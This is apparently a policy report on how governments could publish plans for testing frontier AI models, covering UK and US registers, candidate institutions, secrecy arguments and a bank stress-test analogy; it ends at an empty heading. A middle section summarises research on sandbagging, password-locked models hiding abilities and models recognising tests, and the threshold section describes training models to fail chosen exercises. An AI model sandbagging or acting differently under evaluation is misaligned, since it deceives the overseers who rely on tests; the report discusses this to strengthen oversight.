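While the standard was voluntary, few government bodies used it. The register held seven records in March 2024, Computer Weekly reports. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, only eight of the 32 government bodies that responded said they always or usually complied with the standard.

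Making the standard compulsory increased the number of published records, but slowly at first. In late January 2025, almost a year after the announcement, there were only 33 records, just 18 of them from central government, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives a total of 59 in early May, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives 125 by April 2026.

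| Period | Records at the end | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to March 2024 | 7 | 0.3 |
| March 2024 to January 2025 | 33 | 2.5 |
| January to May 2025 | 59 | 8 |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | 125 | 6 |

The highest count so far is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's undated *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*. This isn't comparable with the much larger American total, because American agencies also list planned systems and many internal ones.

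According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in November 2025 that departments had published "over 36" records, but the official count had passed 59 six months earlier.

None of these counts shows what share of the tools that need a record has one. The government had promised that departments would publish records for all their tools by the end of 2025, and it says they did. But the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* explains that the promise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and left out other public bodies. A department could therefore count as fully compliant without publishing a record for a tool it had overlooked in March. Murray acknowledged in February 2026 that no single system counts every AI tool in government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

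### What helped and what got in the way

The UK made several changes close together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Government Digital Service worked through departments in phases, asking each to search for tools that needed a record. It simplified the template in May 2025, after departments said where they got stuck. The end-of-year deadline followed.

Outside pressure grew in the same months. PublicTechnology asked the responsible minister in January 2025 whether departments would publish records faster. In March the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) addressed the gaps. The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* reports that MPs thought too few departments were open about their algorithms and demanded an update within six months. The number of records grew fastest between January and May, but some of those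 records must have been started before the committee reported. The work depended on the central team, though the press and Parliament probably made it more urgent.

The UK also uses spending approval to encourage publication, although ministers have made this check sound stricter than it is. Murray said that a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool. But according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams are asked for this commitment only if officials have rated their spending request as high-risk or as needing closer control. A team that answers "no" must explain why, but isn't automatically refused. The standard is also a government policy rather than a law, so a future government could drop it without asking Parliament.

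Since 2022, US agencies have had a statutory duty to inventory their AI uses, yet GAO found errors in most large civilian agencies' inventories a year later. A statute makes the duty harder to abandon, but it doesn't resolve officials' confusion about what to record. OMB's list of 20 routine uses addresses one source of that confusion, because officials no longer have to describe every copy of a common office tool.

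Publication rules don't guarantee that people can use what is published. Since February 2025, Australia has required its agencies to publish statements on their use of AI. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney concluded that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative. OMB avoids the first problem by fixing the web address where agencies publish, and both OMB and the UK government reduce the second by prescribing the questions agencies answer.

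### What the registers suggest about assessment plans

A duty to publish assessment plans would probably work better with a fixed date, a set list of questions and one office to collect the answers. OMB's withholding rules for inventories are also worth copying. If they had applied to the US framework, officials would have had to publish every part they could safely release, and could not have withheld anything just to avoid embarrassment.

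Missing entries would be easier to spot in a register of frontier AI models than in one of a government's own software. Few people outside a benefits office know which algorithms it uses, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Google release their major models publicly. If a government promised to report on every model above a public threshold, journalists could compare its reports with the list of releases. The Commerce Department does not yet make this possible. Its *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, renamed after the executive order of September 2026, covers the AI that the department uses, not the frontier models that CAISI tests.

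But a register mostly describes systems that an agency already has, whereas a plan commits officials to future work on other people's models. An agency can fill in a form about its own chatbot without anyone's help, but a promise to test a model in June depends on the developer, who may delay the model until August or refuse access. A missed date is therefore not always the officials' fault, and a plan can handle this by requiring them to publish changes to the schedule.

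The British approach to commercial secrets also depends on the government being the customer, since a company that dislikes the terms can choose not to bid. CAISI and AISI rely on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily, so they have less power to insist on disclosure. This affects the publication of test results more than the publication of a plan, because officials can write most of a plan without any company's secrets.

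The biggest gap in the evidence concerns security agencies. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the central role in deciding which models the US framework covers, but the NSA has never had to publish an AI inventory because it belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The registers show that civilian agencies can learn to comply with a publication duty over several years, but they provide no evidence about how an intelligence agency would respond to one.

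## Which institutions could publish an assessment plan

One agency can publish the plan for a test that another agency runs. For example, NIST could publish the schedule for tests that NSA staff carry out, if it had the authority to commit them to that schedule. How well an institution is suited to publishing a plan depends on its legal authority over the plan, its access to classified and company information, its technical staff, its independence from political leaders and developers, and whether it publishes regularly.

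No candidate does well on all five tests. The ratings below are judgements, based mostly on how each body has behaved so far.

| Institution | Legal authority | Secret information | Technical staff | Independence | Habit of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House offices | Strong | Strong | Few testers | Weak | Weak |
| NSA | Strong for covered models | Strong | Strong in cyber | Weak from the president, stronger from developers | Weak |
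| CAISSI | Weak | Good, if companies agree | Small team | Weak | Strong on methods, weak on American models |
| AISI | Weak | Good, if companies agree | Strong | Mixed | Strong on priorities |
| EU AI Office | Strong | Strong on company information | Small team | Fair | Strong on rules, weak on results |
| Congress and GAO | Strong for Congress | Good, with some disputes | Few testers | Strong from the president | Strong |
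| International Network | None | Whatever members share | Members' own staff | Mixed | Strong on methods |

### White House offices and the Super Intelligence Force

A White House office could publish a plan quickly, because the president can direct the agencies that would carry it out. So far the White House has chosen not to, and its newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, has not yet shown whether it will be more open.

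Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the Force, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts that period from October 15, when the Force adopted its charter, so it should end around February 12, 2027.

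At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts. The council will evaluate AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other fields with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models. This scope is much broader than that of Executive Order 14409, which focuses on cybersecurity. The report could therefore help officials write the first part of an assessment plan, which lists the risks to be assessed, but it may not specify who will test which models or when.

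Officials do not appear to have said whether the council's report will be public. The White House mentioned the report in its November statement, but the account ABC News published includes no promise to release it. The council's past practice is more encouraging. In April 2024 it streamed a meeting where it considered approving a report on AI in scientific research, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). The Federal Advisory Committee Act also generally requires such councils to meet in public and make their reports available, with exceptions for classified material. Those exceptions could cover some of a report on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but probably not all of it.

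The council is not very independent of the companies it will write about. Its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*. Zuckerberg would be advising the president on how to hold AI developers, including his own company, accountable. The council isn't independent of the White House either, because one of its two co-chairs, Michael Kratsios, directs the White House science office.

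The Force has concentrated on what companies should do. It told them to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On December 3 its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the September accord, and companies are supposed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The public now knows when to ask whether companies have hired auditors, but has no comparable date for any of the government's own tests.

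Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, thinks industry self-regulation can work. But he argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that safety and public trust will also require the government and other affected groups to take part.

### The NSA and the proposal for outside assessors

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director the authority to decide which models count as covered frontier models. The agency also has the classified information and cyber expertise to design the benchmarks. But secrecy is central to its work. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the NSA's role with how other US agencies review drugs, vehicles and environmental permits. Those agencies variously publish their criteria, ask for public comments, and keep records that courts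 and journalists can eventually examine.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026), Mingyan Liu raises the concern that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

The first is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Contractors run these centers, and the government funds them to do research that neither its own agencies nor private companies can do as well alone. Liu names four with experience in AI and cybersecurity:

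- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

A research center would assess a developer's model, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The procedure resembles FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. But cloud companies usually pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to please them. The research centers don't rely on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

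Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would be "function-based", which suggests that they would depend on what an organisation does. For example, they might require a partner to run a water system and be able to install security fixes within a week. A utility could then check whether it qualified, even if no AI company had put it on a customer list. NIST could publish the criteria without naming any partners.

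Adding another assessor would take time and money. Liu considers the cost manageable because the four centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. These make it easier to start, but the extra work still needs funding, and Executive Order 14409 provides no new money. Time may be the harder problem, because if the NSA and a research center both have to examine a model within the same 30 days, each will have less time unless they work in parallel.

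The centers are independent of AI companies but not of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsoring agency. That relationship is supposed to help them give objective advice, because they know the agency's needs well and can keep skilled staff. It also gives them a reason not to embarrass the sponsor. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers on Liu's list. The NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking the work of the agency that funds it.

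The government could reduce this conflict by choosing a national laboratory that the Energy Department sponsors, or by letting assessors report disagreements to Congress. Even then, the proposal would mainly improve classified reviews. The public would learn who assesses models and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, but the benchmarks and threshold could stay as secret as they are now.

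### Standards and testing bodies

CAISSI and AISI are better placed to explain how a test works. NIST has continued to publish CAISSI's work on methods, including a paper on the statistical analysis of language model evaluations and another on the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment. CAISSI could also write down who tests a model and what access they get, since it negotiates those terms with companies. The US framework may borrow from its work, since the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

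CAISSI would need more money and a firmer legal basis to take responsibility for a whole assessment plan. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes a larger role for the center. Under the proposal, Congress would make the center permanent, give it access to classified computers, and eventually require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before release. The center would also certify outside assessors and set standards for their work.

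Under OpenAI's proposal, the center could recommend safeguards but couldn't approve or block a release. If it missed a fixed deadline, the company could release its model without penalty. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. This would produce more public information than the present system, although the tested company would present the results. If CAISSI published its own summary, readers could check whether the company had left out the worst findings.

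OpenAI would benefit from some of these terms, since it would keep control over its releases and Congress would override state laws on the same risks. But it would also face tests and yearly audits. The proposal also calls for clear rules on when a new version needs another evaluation, which would help fill a gap that De Mooy identified in the US framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded center would need a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, roughly 7 to 15 times its current one, plus $155 million to $275 million for setup. The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and computers secure enough to resist attacks by foreign governments.

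The computers matter because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign government might try to steal. The center wouldn't need many. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models. Without a sufficiently secure site, the center couldn't safely hold the weights, so it couldn't carry out a plan that included tests on them.

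More money wouldn't protect the center from political pressure. The memo proposes making the center's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. That would give the center more influence but also bring it closer to the officials who reportedly told it to stop publishing. The memo also proposes yearly reports to Congress and a GAO review after three years, but these would help only if Congress or GAO made the important parts public.

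Government purchasing could give CAISSI some leverage before Congress acts. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. OpenAI supports going further by barring agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. Companies that want to sell to the government would have a reason to accept published testing terms, much as British suppliers are supposed to accept the UK's rules on algorithmic records.

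### Regulators, legislatures and auditors

A regulator can state the consequences of a bad result with more authority than a testing body that relies on consent. The EU's AI Office can already do this because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. The Office could write all eight parts of a plan for the EU market, although it has published little about its methods and timing. New York's new office could also write rules on risk assessment, but it would be less able to specify tests that depend on classified information.

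Congress could specify in law which models are covered, what the consequences are, how to bring a challenge and when reports are due. That would make a plan much harder for a president to withdraw or keep secret. Technical methods are poorly suited to a statute, though, because testers may need to change them every few months. Congress could leave those details to an agency and require it to publish and update its methods.

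GAO can check whether officials followed a plan even though it has little capacity to test models. It could compare the number of models an agency promised to test with the number it tested, then ask what happened to the rest. GAO found missing information this way when it audited AI inventories. It has a legal right to most agency records, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, so Congress might need to state explicitly that GAO can see the NSA's reviews.

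### International bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science publishes the results of joint work and advice on methods. Its members tested AI agents together and published an account in July 2025. In February 2026 the network released a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST. The practices include preregistration and keeping some test questions private. A government could cite them in its own plan to show what standard its testers follow, and cite the open questions to show where experts still disagree.

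The network has no power over developers and can't commit its members to test a particular model. Its members aren't guaranteed the same access as each other, as AISI found when the White House asked American companies to withhold their models. So the network can speak with authority about methods, but each government has to supply the other seven parts of its plan.

Two newer bodies have broader membership but less experience of testing. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reviews evidence about AI's risks and benefits, and this work could help governments choose what to test for. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes include promoting safe AI, but it is too new to have a record of publishing.

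| Institution | Parts it could state with authority |
|---|---|
| White House offices | Risks covered, consequences within existing law, legal authority, reporting schedule |
| NSA | Models covered under the order, methods for cyber tests |
| CAISSI | Who assesses and with what access, timing under its agreements, methods |
| AISI | Risks it studies, who assesses, methods, its own reporting schedule |
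| EU AI Office | All eight, for models on the EU market |
| Congress | Models covered, consequences, legal authority and challenge, reporting schedule |
| GAO | None in advance, but it could report on whether agencies followed the plan |
| International Network | Methods |

Several agencies would have to write a complete US plan. CAISI is probably the best one to publish it, because it is part of NIST, which already issues drafts for comment and then revises them. But CAISI can't set duties for the NSA or the Treasury, so the president or Congress would have to tell those agencies to contribute to the plan and follow the published version.

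### China and other countries in a 24-country study

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers there and at other Chinese institutions wrote the study, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax.

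The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, which they grouped into 22 indicators. Each country gets one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top to D at the bottom. They didn't combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking.

The disclosure indicator's six questions ask whether the country has a law on AI disclosure or labelling, whether its companies or other organisations publish transparency reports, make safety commitments and report progress on them, and whether the government issues guidance and supervises disclosure.

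| Tier | What a country needs for disclosure |
|---|---|
| S | A yes to all six questions |
| A | A law, plus reports or commitments, plus official guidance or supervision |
| B | A law, plus reports, commitments or official guidance |
| C | A law, reports, commitments or official guidance |
| D | None of the things that would qualify for C |

More than 40% of the 24 countries, or at least ten, reached S or A. But none of the six questions covers what the government publishes about its own tests.

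For China, the study lists rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents, and notes that Chinese companies have signed a joint safety commitment. The labelling rules and the commitment should be enough to place China in at least tier B, even without any evidence about which models Chinese officials plan to test for dangerous capabilities.

The United States should also reach at least tier B, because the researchers count state laws and California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks. The White House decided to withhold its testing framework almost four weeks before the researchers stopped collecting evidence on August 31, 2026, but that decision wouldn't lower the American tier. The United Kingdom could rank below both countries despite AISI's openness, because it can't rise above tier C unless the researchers found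 a British law that requires AI disclosure or labelling.

Other questions in the study come closer to an assessment plan. They cover whether a country has arrangements for assessing safety before deployment, official guidance on evaluating models, and published official findings on particular systems. Fewer than 40% of the countries reached tier S or A on the indicator for testing and red-teaming. A country can get credit on this indicator when a university or company publishes test results, so a high tier doesn't necessarily mean that the government has a plan.

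The researchers warn that a "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so they can't tell a secret plan from a missing one. This matters less for a study of publication than for a study of safety, since a plan that trained researchers can't find is of little use to the public. But they could also have missed a published document because of a language barrier or a hard-to-reach official website. They chose countries partly because public information was available, so the average country outside the sample may disclose less.

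The study also leaves out military uses of AI, so it is less informative about countries where defense or intelligence agencies do much of the testing. It could still cover civilian testing plans by adding one more yes-or-no question about whether the government has said in advance which models it will test.

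## What can be published and what can be withheld

Governments already publish parts of their plans for assessing frontier AI, but the parts differ by government. The table sorts the eight parts of a plan by how much official documents reveal about each, excluding leaks and press reports. "Withheld" includes anything officials may never have written down, because outsiders can't distinguish that from what is kept secret. California doesn't test models, so its column covers the state's rules for companies and its review of their reports.

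| Part of a plan | US framework | UK | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Partly public: the order names cyber capabilities | Public | Public | Public |
| Models covered | Withheld: the threshold is classified | Partly public: criteria for choosing models, but no list | Public | Public |
| Who assesses, and with what access | Partly public: the order names the officials | Partly public: AISI names partners but not the terms of access | Public | Partly public: companies assess themselves and describe any outside evaluators |
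| Timing | Partly public: up to 30 days | Partly public: before and after release, with no dates | Partly public: deadlines for companies, none for official tests | Partly public: deadlines for companies, none for the state's reviews |
| Methods and standards of evidence | Withheld | Partly public: outlines and software, but not high-risk tasks | Withheld: no list of official tests or scores | Partly public: companies' frameworks, but no state standard |
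| Consequences | Withheld | Withheld | Public | Partly public: fines for broken promises, no set response to a dangerous result |
| Legal authority and challenge | Partly public: voluntary, with no appeal described | Partly public: no power to compel, no stated means of challenge | Public | Public |
| Reporting and revision | Withheld | Partly public: frequent reports, no fixed schedule | Partly public: a list of covered models, but no duty to publish results | Public |

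None of the four publishes its methods in full, which makes sense because methods are the most useful part to someone who wants to cheat. The governments differ most in what they publish about the models covered, the consequences and the legal authority, none of which would reveal test questions. The EU and California set these out in legislation, which has to be public. The White House and AISI rely on voluntary agreements, so nothing required them to publish these details. The differences therefore seem to depend more on how each system was created than on how dangerous the information is. Danger may still explain part of the difference, because the EU and California select models mainly by computation, which reveals less than a measure of what a model can do.

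### The case for secrecy

Officials have claimed that releasing the US framework would damage national security, but they have not publicly explained how. The strongest explanation they could give, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, is that adversaries would learn what American testers check and what they miss.

If American officials published a plan to test whether models can take over one make of controller used in water plants, a hostile government could infer that the officials are worried about those controllers, perhaps because nobody has a good defence yet. A list of risks that officials won't test for could be even more useful to that government, because it would suggest where a model's dangerous abilities might go unnoticed.

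This is a good argument against publishing details, but a weaker one against publishing broad categories. The Next Web argues that attackers gain little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes. AISI has publicly named cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse among its priorities since 2024. A government could also reserve the right to run unannounced tests, so an adversary couldn't treat the published list as complete. Developers would get less warning, but officials could promise to hear from a company before acting on the results of these tests.

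Developers might exploit a plan too. If a high score on a hacking test would delay a release, a company could train its model to fail the exercises while keeping most of its hacking ability, and the government would clear a dangerous model. The usual proposal, to keep the exercises private and publish everything else, protects the test only if a company needs the exercises to cheat.

A voluntary system also depends on companies sharing unreleased models and descriptions of their safeguards. They may stop if they fear that an official will publish this material or that a court will order its release. Strict protection for what companies submit addresses that fear, and officials can still publish their own rules, which needn't contain any company's secrets. OpenAI has proposed that developers publish the findings of government evaluations of their models, so at least one large company doesn't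 seem to regard disclosure as a reason not to participate.

The last worry is that public rules go out of date. A threshold that covers two models in January might cover every major release by December, and officials who have to consult the public before each change may delay it. A government can reduce this problem by giving its plan an expiry date, or by letting officials revise it immediately and take comments for the next version. Secret rules also go out of date, and outsiders can't point out when they have.

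### The case for disclosure

Published terms give companies time to prepare for a review. Executive Order 14409 lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, but only if it is already building the model, and the developer's customers can't ask at all. A bank that plans to move its fraud checks to a new model in March has to guess whether the government will still be reviewing that model then.

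Secrecy also favours the companies that officials choose to brief. The Next Web reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview of the US framework. The White House could answer that few small developers build frontier models, that the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and that officials can brief more companies. In The Next Web's view, including open-source developers would resolve most of the complaint about competition. But including them would not help a company founded next year, or the investors deciding whether to fund it.

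Outside readers can also help correct mistakes. De Mooy noticed from the public order alone that it doesn't say when the 30 days begin, and a reader of the full framework might find more. However, the people with the most time to comment work for the companies under review. They will object to a test that is too strict but have little reason to mention one that is too easy. Officials would need to seek out academics and security researchers, who can build their reputations by finding dangers that others missed.

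Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot but don't prevent it, because an official can apply a vague rule strictly to one company and leniently to another. To compare how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, the public would have needed the criteria and a short statement of reasons for each decision.

Officials can offer legislators closed briefings, which would answer many of their questions, but a member of Congress still couldn't show the framework to an outside engineer and ask whether its methods make sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its coalition want Congress to have the text, but they don't specify in their letter which portions the government may withhold, so they leave the hardest part of the problem to officials.

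### When models have seen the questions

To test how much models gain from seeing questions in advance, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems that matched a popular public benchmark in style and difficulty (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models showed little sign of this.

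A developer who intends the effect can make it much larger. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a small model on reworded test questions. The model then scored about as well as GPT-4, a far more capable model, on several benchmarks. Filters that search training data for matching text did not catch the reworded questions.

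Both studies examine inflated scores. On a test for dangerous abilities, memorised answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which could unfairly delay its release but wouldn't put the public at risk. A company that wants to avoid restrictions needs a low score.

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the user entered a password. The training used artificially generated questions, but without the password the models also did badly on a separate benchmark of dangerous knowledge not used in training. A dishonest developer might therefore need to know only the subject of a government test to make a model underperform on it, and Executive Order 14409 already names that subject.

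Keeping the test questions secret is still worthwhile because it prevents ordinary memorisation and the crudest kind of cheating, but testers also have to look for hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability without the password. A government worried that its tests will be gamed therefore has a strong reason to insist on permission to fine-tune the models it tests, and it can publish this requirement without weakening the test.

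These experiments used models that are at least two years old. Newer models are more capable and more often recognise when they are being tested, so the problem has probably become harder.

### The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has had a long public dispute over how much to reveal about a test that banks might game. Every year it estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession. It writes a scenario that includes figures such as unemployment and house prices, then uses 21 models to project each bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters.

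Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, each bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 13% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) to 10.5% in the scenario, and the bank plans a year of dividends worth 0.5%. The test then adds 3% to its capital requirement. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that is $30 billion, so a small change in one model can change the requirement by billions of dollars.

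Business groups sued the Federal Reserve in 2024, claiming that its opacity violated the law on how agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Fed responded in October 2025 with *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to disclose much more about its stress test models. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes but was disappointed that they had taken a lawsuit.

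| Information | Before the proposal | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks take the test | Public | Public |
| How a result affects required capital | Public | Public |
| Each bank's results | Public every June | Public every June |
| Scenarios | Final version by February 15 | Draft by October 15, with at least 30 days for comments |
| Models | General structure and main variables | Equations, variables and coefficients |
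| Important changes to models | No guaranteed chance to comment | Public comment and a response before use |

Several parts of an assessment plan were therefore public before the dispute began. The two sides argued mostly about the test materials, because a bank that has the equations and the scenario can calculate its own result in advance.

Governor Michael Barr, the only board member to vote against the proposal, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that the models should stay private. He expected banks to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate, and to adjust their balance sheets temporarily to look safer on the day of the test. He also feared a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object only to the parts of the models that raise their capital requirements. If disclosure turned out to be a mistake, the board could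 not undo it.

Barr also warned that banks might invest less in finding their own risks and concentrate on the ones in the official models, so they would all miss the same risks. AI companies could similarly neglect any danger missing from a government's list. Requiring companies to carry out their own broader assessments, as the EU does, would make this less likely.

The Federal Reserve agreed that disclosure could make the tests easier to game, and it proposed two changes to prevent this. It would test banks on their balance sheets from September 30 instead of December 31, so they couldn't rearrange their assets after seeing the draft scenario. It would also choose the date for testing the biggest trading portfolios from a full year instead of a five-month period, and announce the date only after it had passed. The first change would mean that the test uses data a quarter older.

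No one knows how much gaming these measures will prevent. Barr complained that the proposal did not try to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital. His own figure of about $115 billion was the extra capital that three revised models would have projected for the banks in past tests, before any bank changed its behaviour. The Federal Reserve expected changes to another model to largely offset this effect. It also cited work from 2019 and 2020 on how banks behave around stress tests, so concern about gaming predates the publication of the equations.

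The June 2026 results don't settle the question either. Banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), but gaming, stronger banks, revised models or an easier scenario could each have contributed. Barr had already described the proposed 2026 scenario as relatively mild.

There is better evidence that consultation causes delays. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first take public feedback on its models into account. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, argued that this was the stagnation he had predicted. A worse case came before the 2008 financial crisis, when a housing regulator used a stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi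 and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and the test failed to warn of the losses that led the government to rescue both companies.

Public comments have brought some benefit in return. The draft scenarios for 2026 attracted only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, and the final versions were much the same as the drafts. But *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that comments on the wider proposal led to two new provisions in the final rules.

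On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve Board voted six to one to change its bank stress tests (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will take comment on the scenarios and models every year and, starting in 2028, average results over two years. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the more damaging one will count (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Federal Reserve expects capital requirements to swing about half as much from year to year and their overall level to change little.

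Barr dissented again. He had earlier suggested separating the stress tests from capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the tests, and supervisors could keep changing them. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, similarly wants the tests to be a flexible way to find weaknesses.

A government that tests AI could publish a stable procedure for tests that can delay a release, and keep a changing set of private tests for research. If a private test revealed a serious danger, officials could run the public procedure before restricting the model.

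It could also copy the idea of locking in what is being tested before revealing the test. A company would submit its model, and testers would then draw exercises at random from a large private collection. At release, the company would have to show that it was shipping the same version or submit the new one for another test. This would stop a company from adapting its model to the exercises drawn, but not from hiding the model's hacking ability in general before submission.

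The comparison is limited because banks can't refuse the stress test, whereas AI companies can refuse to take part in the US framework. AI developers can also hide a model's capabilities behind a password, and banks have no similar way to hide a loan. But even if Barr was right about the equations, his objections give the White House little reason to withhold the kinds of information that the Federal Reserve published all along.

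### The threshold for a covered frontier model

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is the hardest item to classify, because developers need to know it but could exploit it. Officials could describe such a threshold at three levels of detail. The examples below use a fictional Testing Office, which restricts a model that completes 10 of 40 break-in exercises.

| What officials publish | Example | What a developer learns | What an attacker learns |
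|---|---|---|---|
| The category | "Models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software" | Which ability to measure before asking for a review | That the government worries about hacking |
| The score | "Ten of 40 exercises" | How strong a model may be before officials respond | Roughly how capable an unrestricted model can be |
| The questions | The 40 exercises and their solutions | How to pass or fail each exercise | Which attacks the testers consider realistic, and how to carry them out |

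Publishing the category of capability gives developers useful notice with almost no downside. The current order only says "advanced cyber capabilities", and a sentence about finding and exploiting unknown flaws would be clearer. A company whose models can't yet find such flaws would then know that it is probably far below the threshold, though it wouldn't know exactly where the threshold is.

Whether to publish the score is less clear-cut. A developer without the exercises can't measure its model's exact result, which also depends partly on chance. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of completing each exercise, independently of the others. It will complete ten or more about 56% of the time. To lower that to about 7%, the developer would have to reduce the chance on each exercise to 15%, a cut of two-fifths. If the reduction is genuine, the threshold has served its purpose of making the model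 safer.

A developer with the exercises would find it much easier to train the model to fail only the few that would take it over the threshold, leaving the rest of its hacking ability intact. Publishing the exercises would also give attackers worked examples. The exercises should therefore stay private while testers use them, but the score could be public if testers also check for hidden abilities.

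Another drawback of publishing the score is that when the Testing Office releases a model without restrictions, everyone learns that the model completed fewer than ten exercises. A foreign intelligence service could use that to compare models, but the information is imprecise, and the service could learn more by testing the released model itself.

Officials who still don't want to publish a score could use a public rule, based on computation or public benchmark results, to choose which models to test, and a private score to determine which of those count as covered. Developers would know in advance whether to expect a review, though not its outcome. The public rule would have to select a broad range of models, because computation is a poor guide to danger and companies can train for public benchmarks.

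### Redactions, delays, annexes and cleared reviewers

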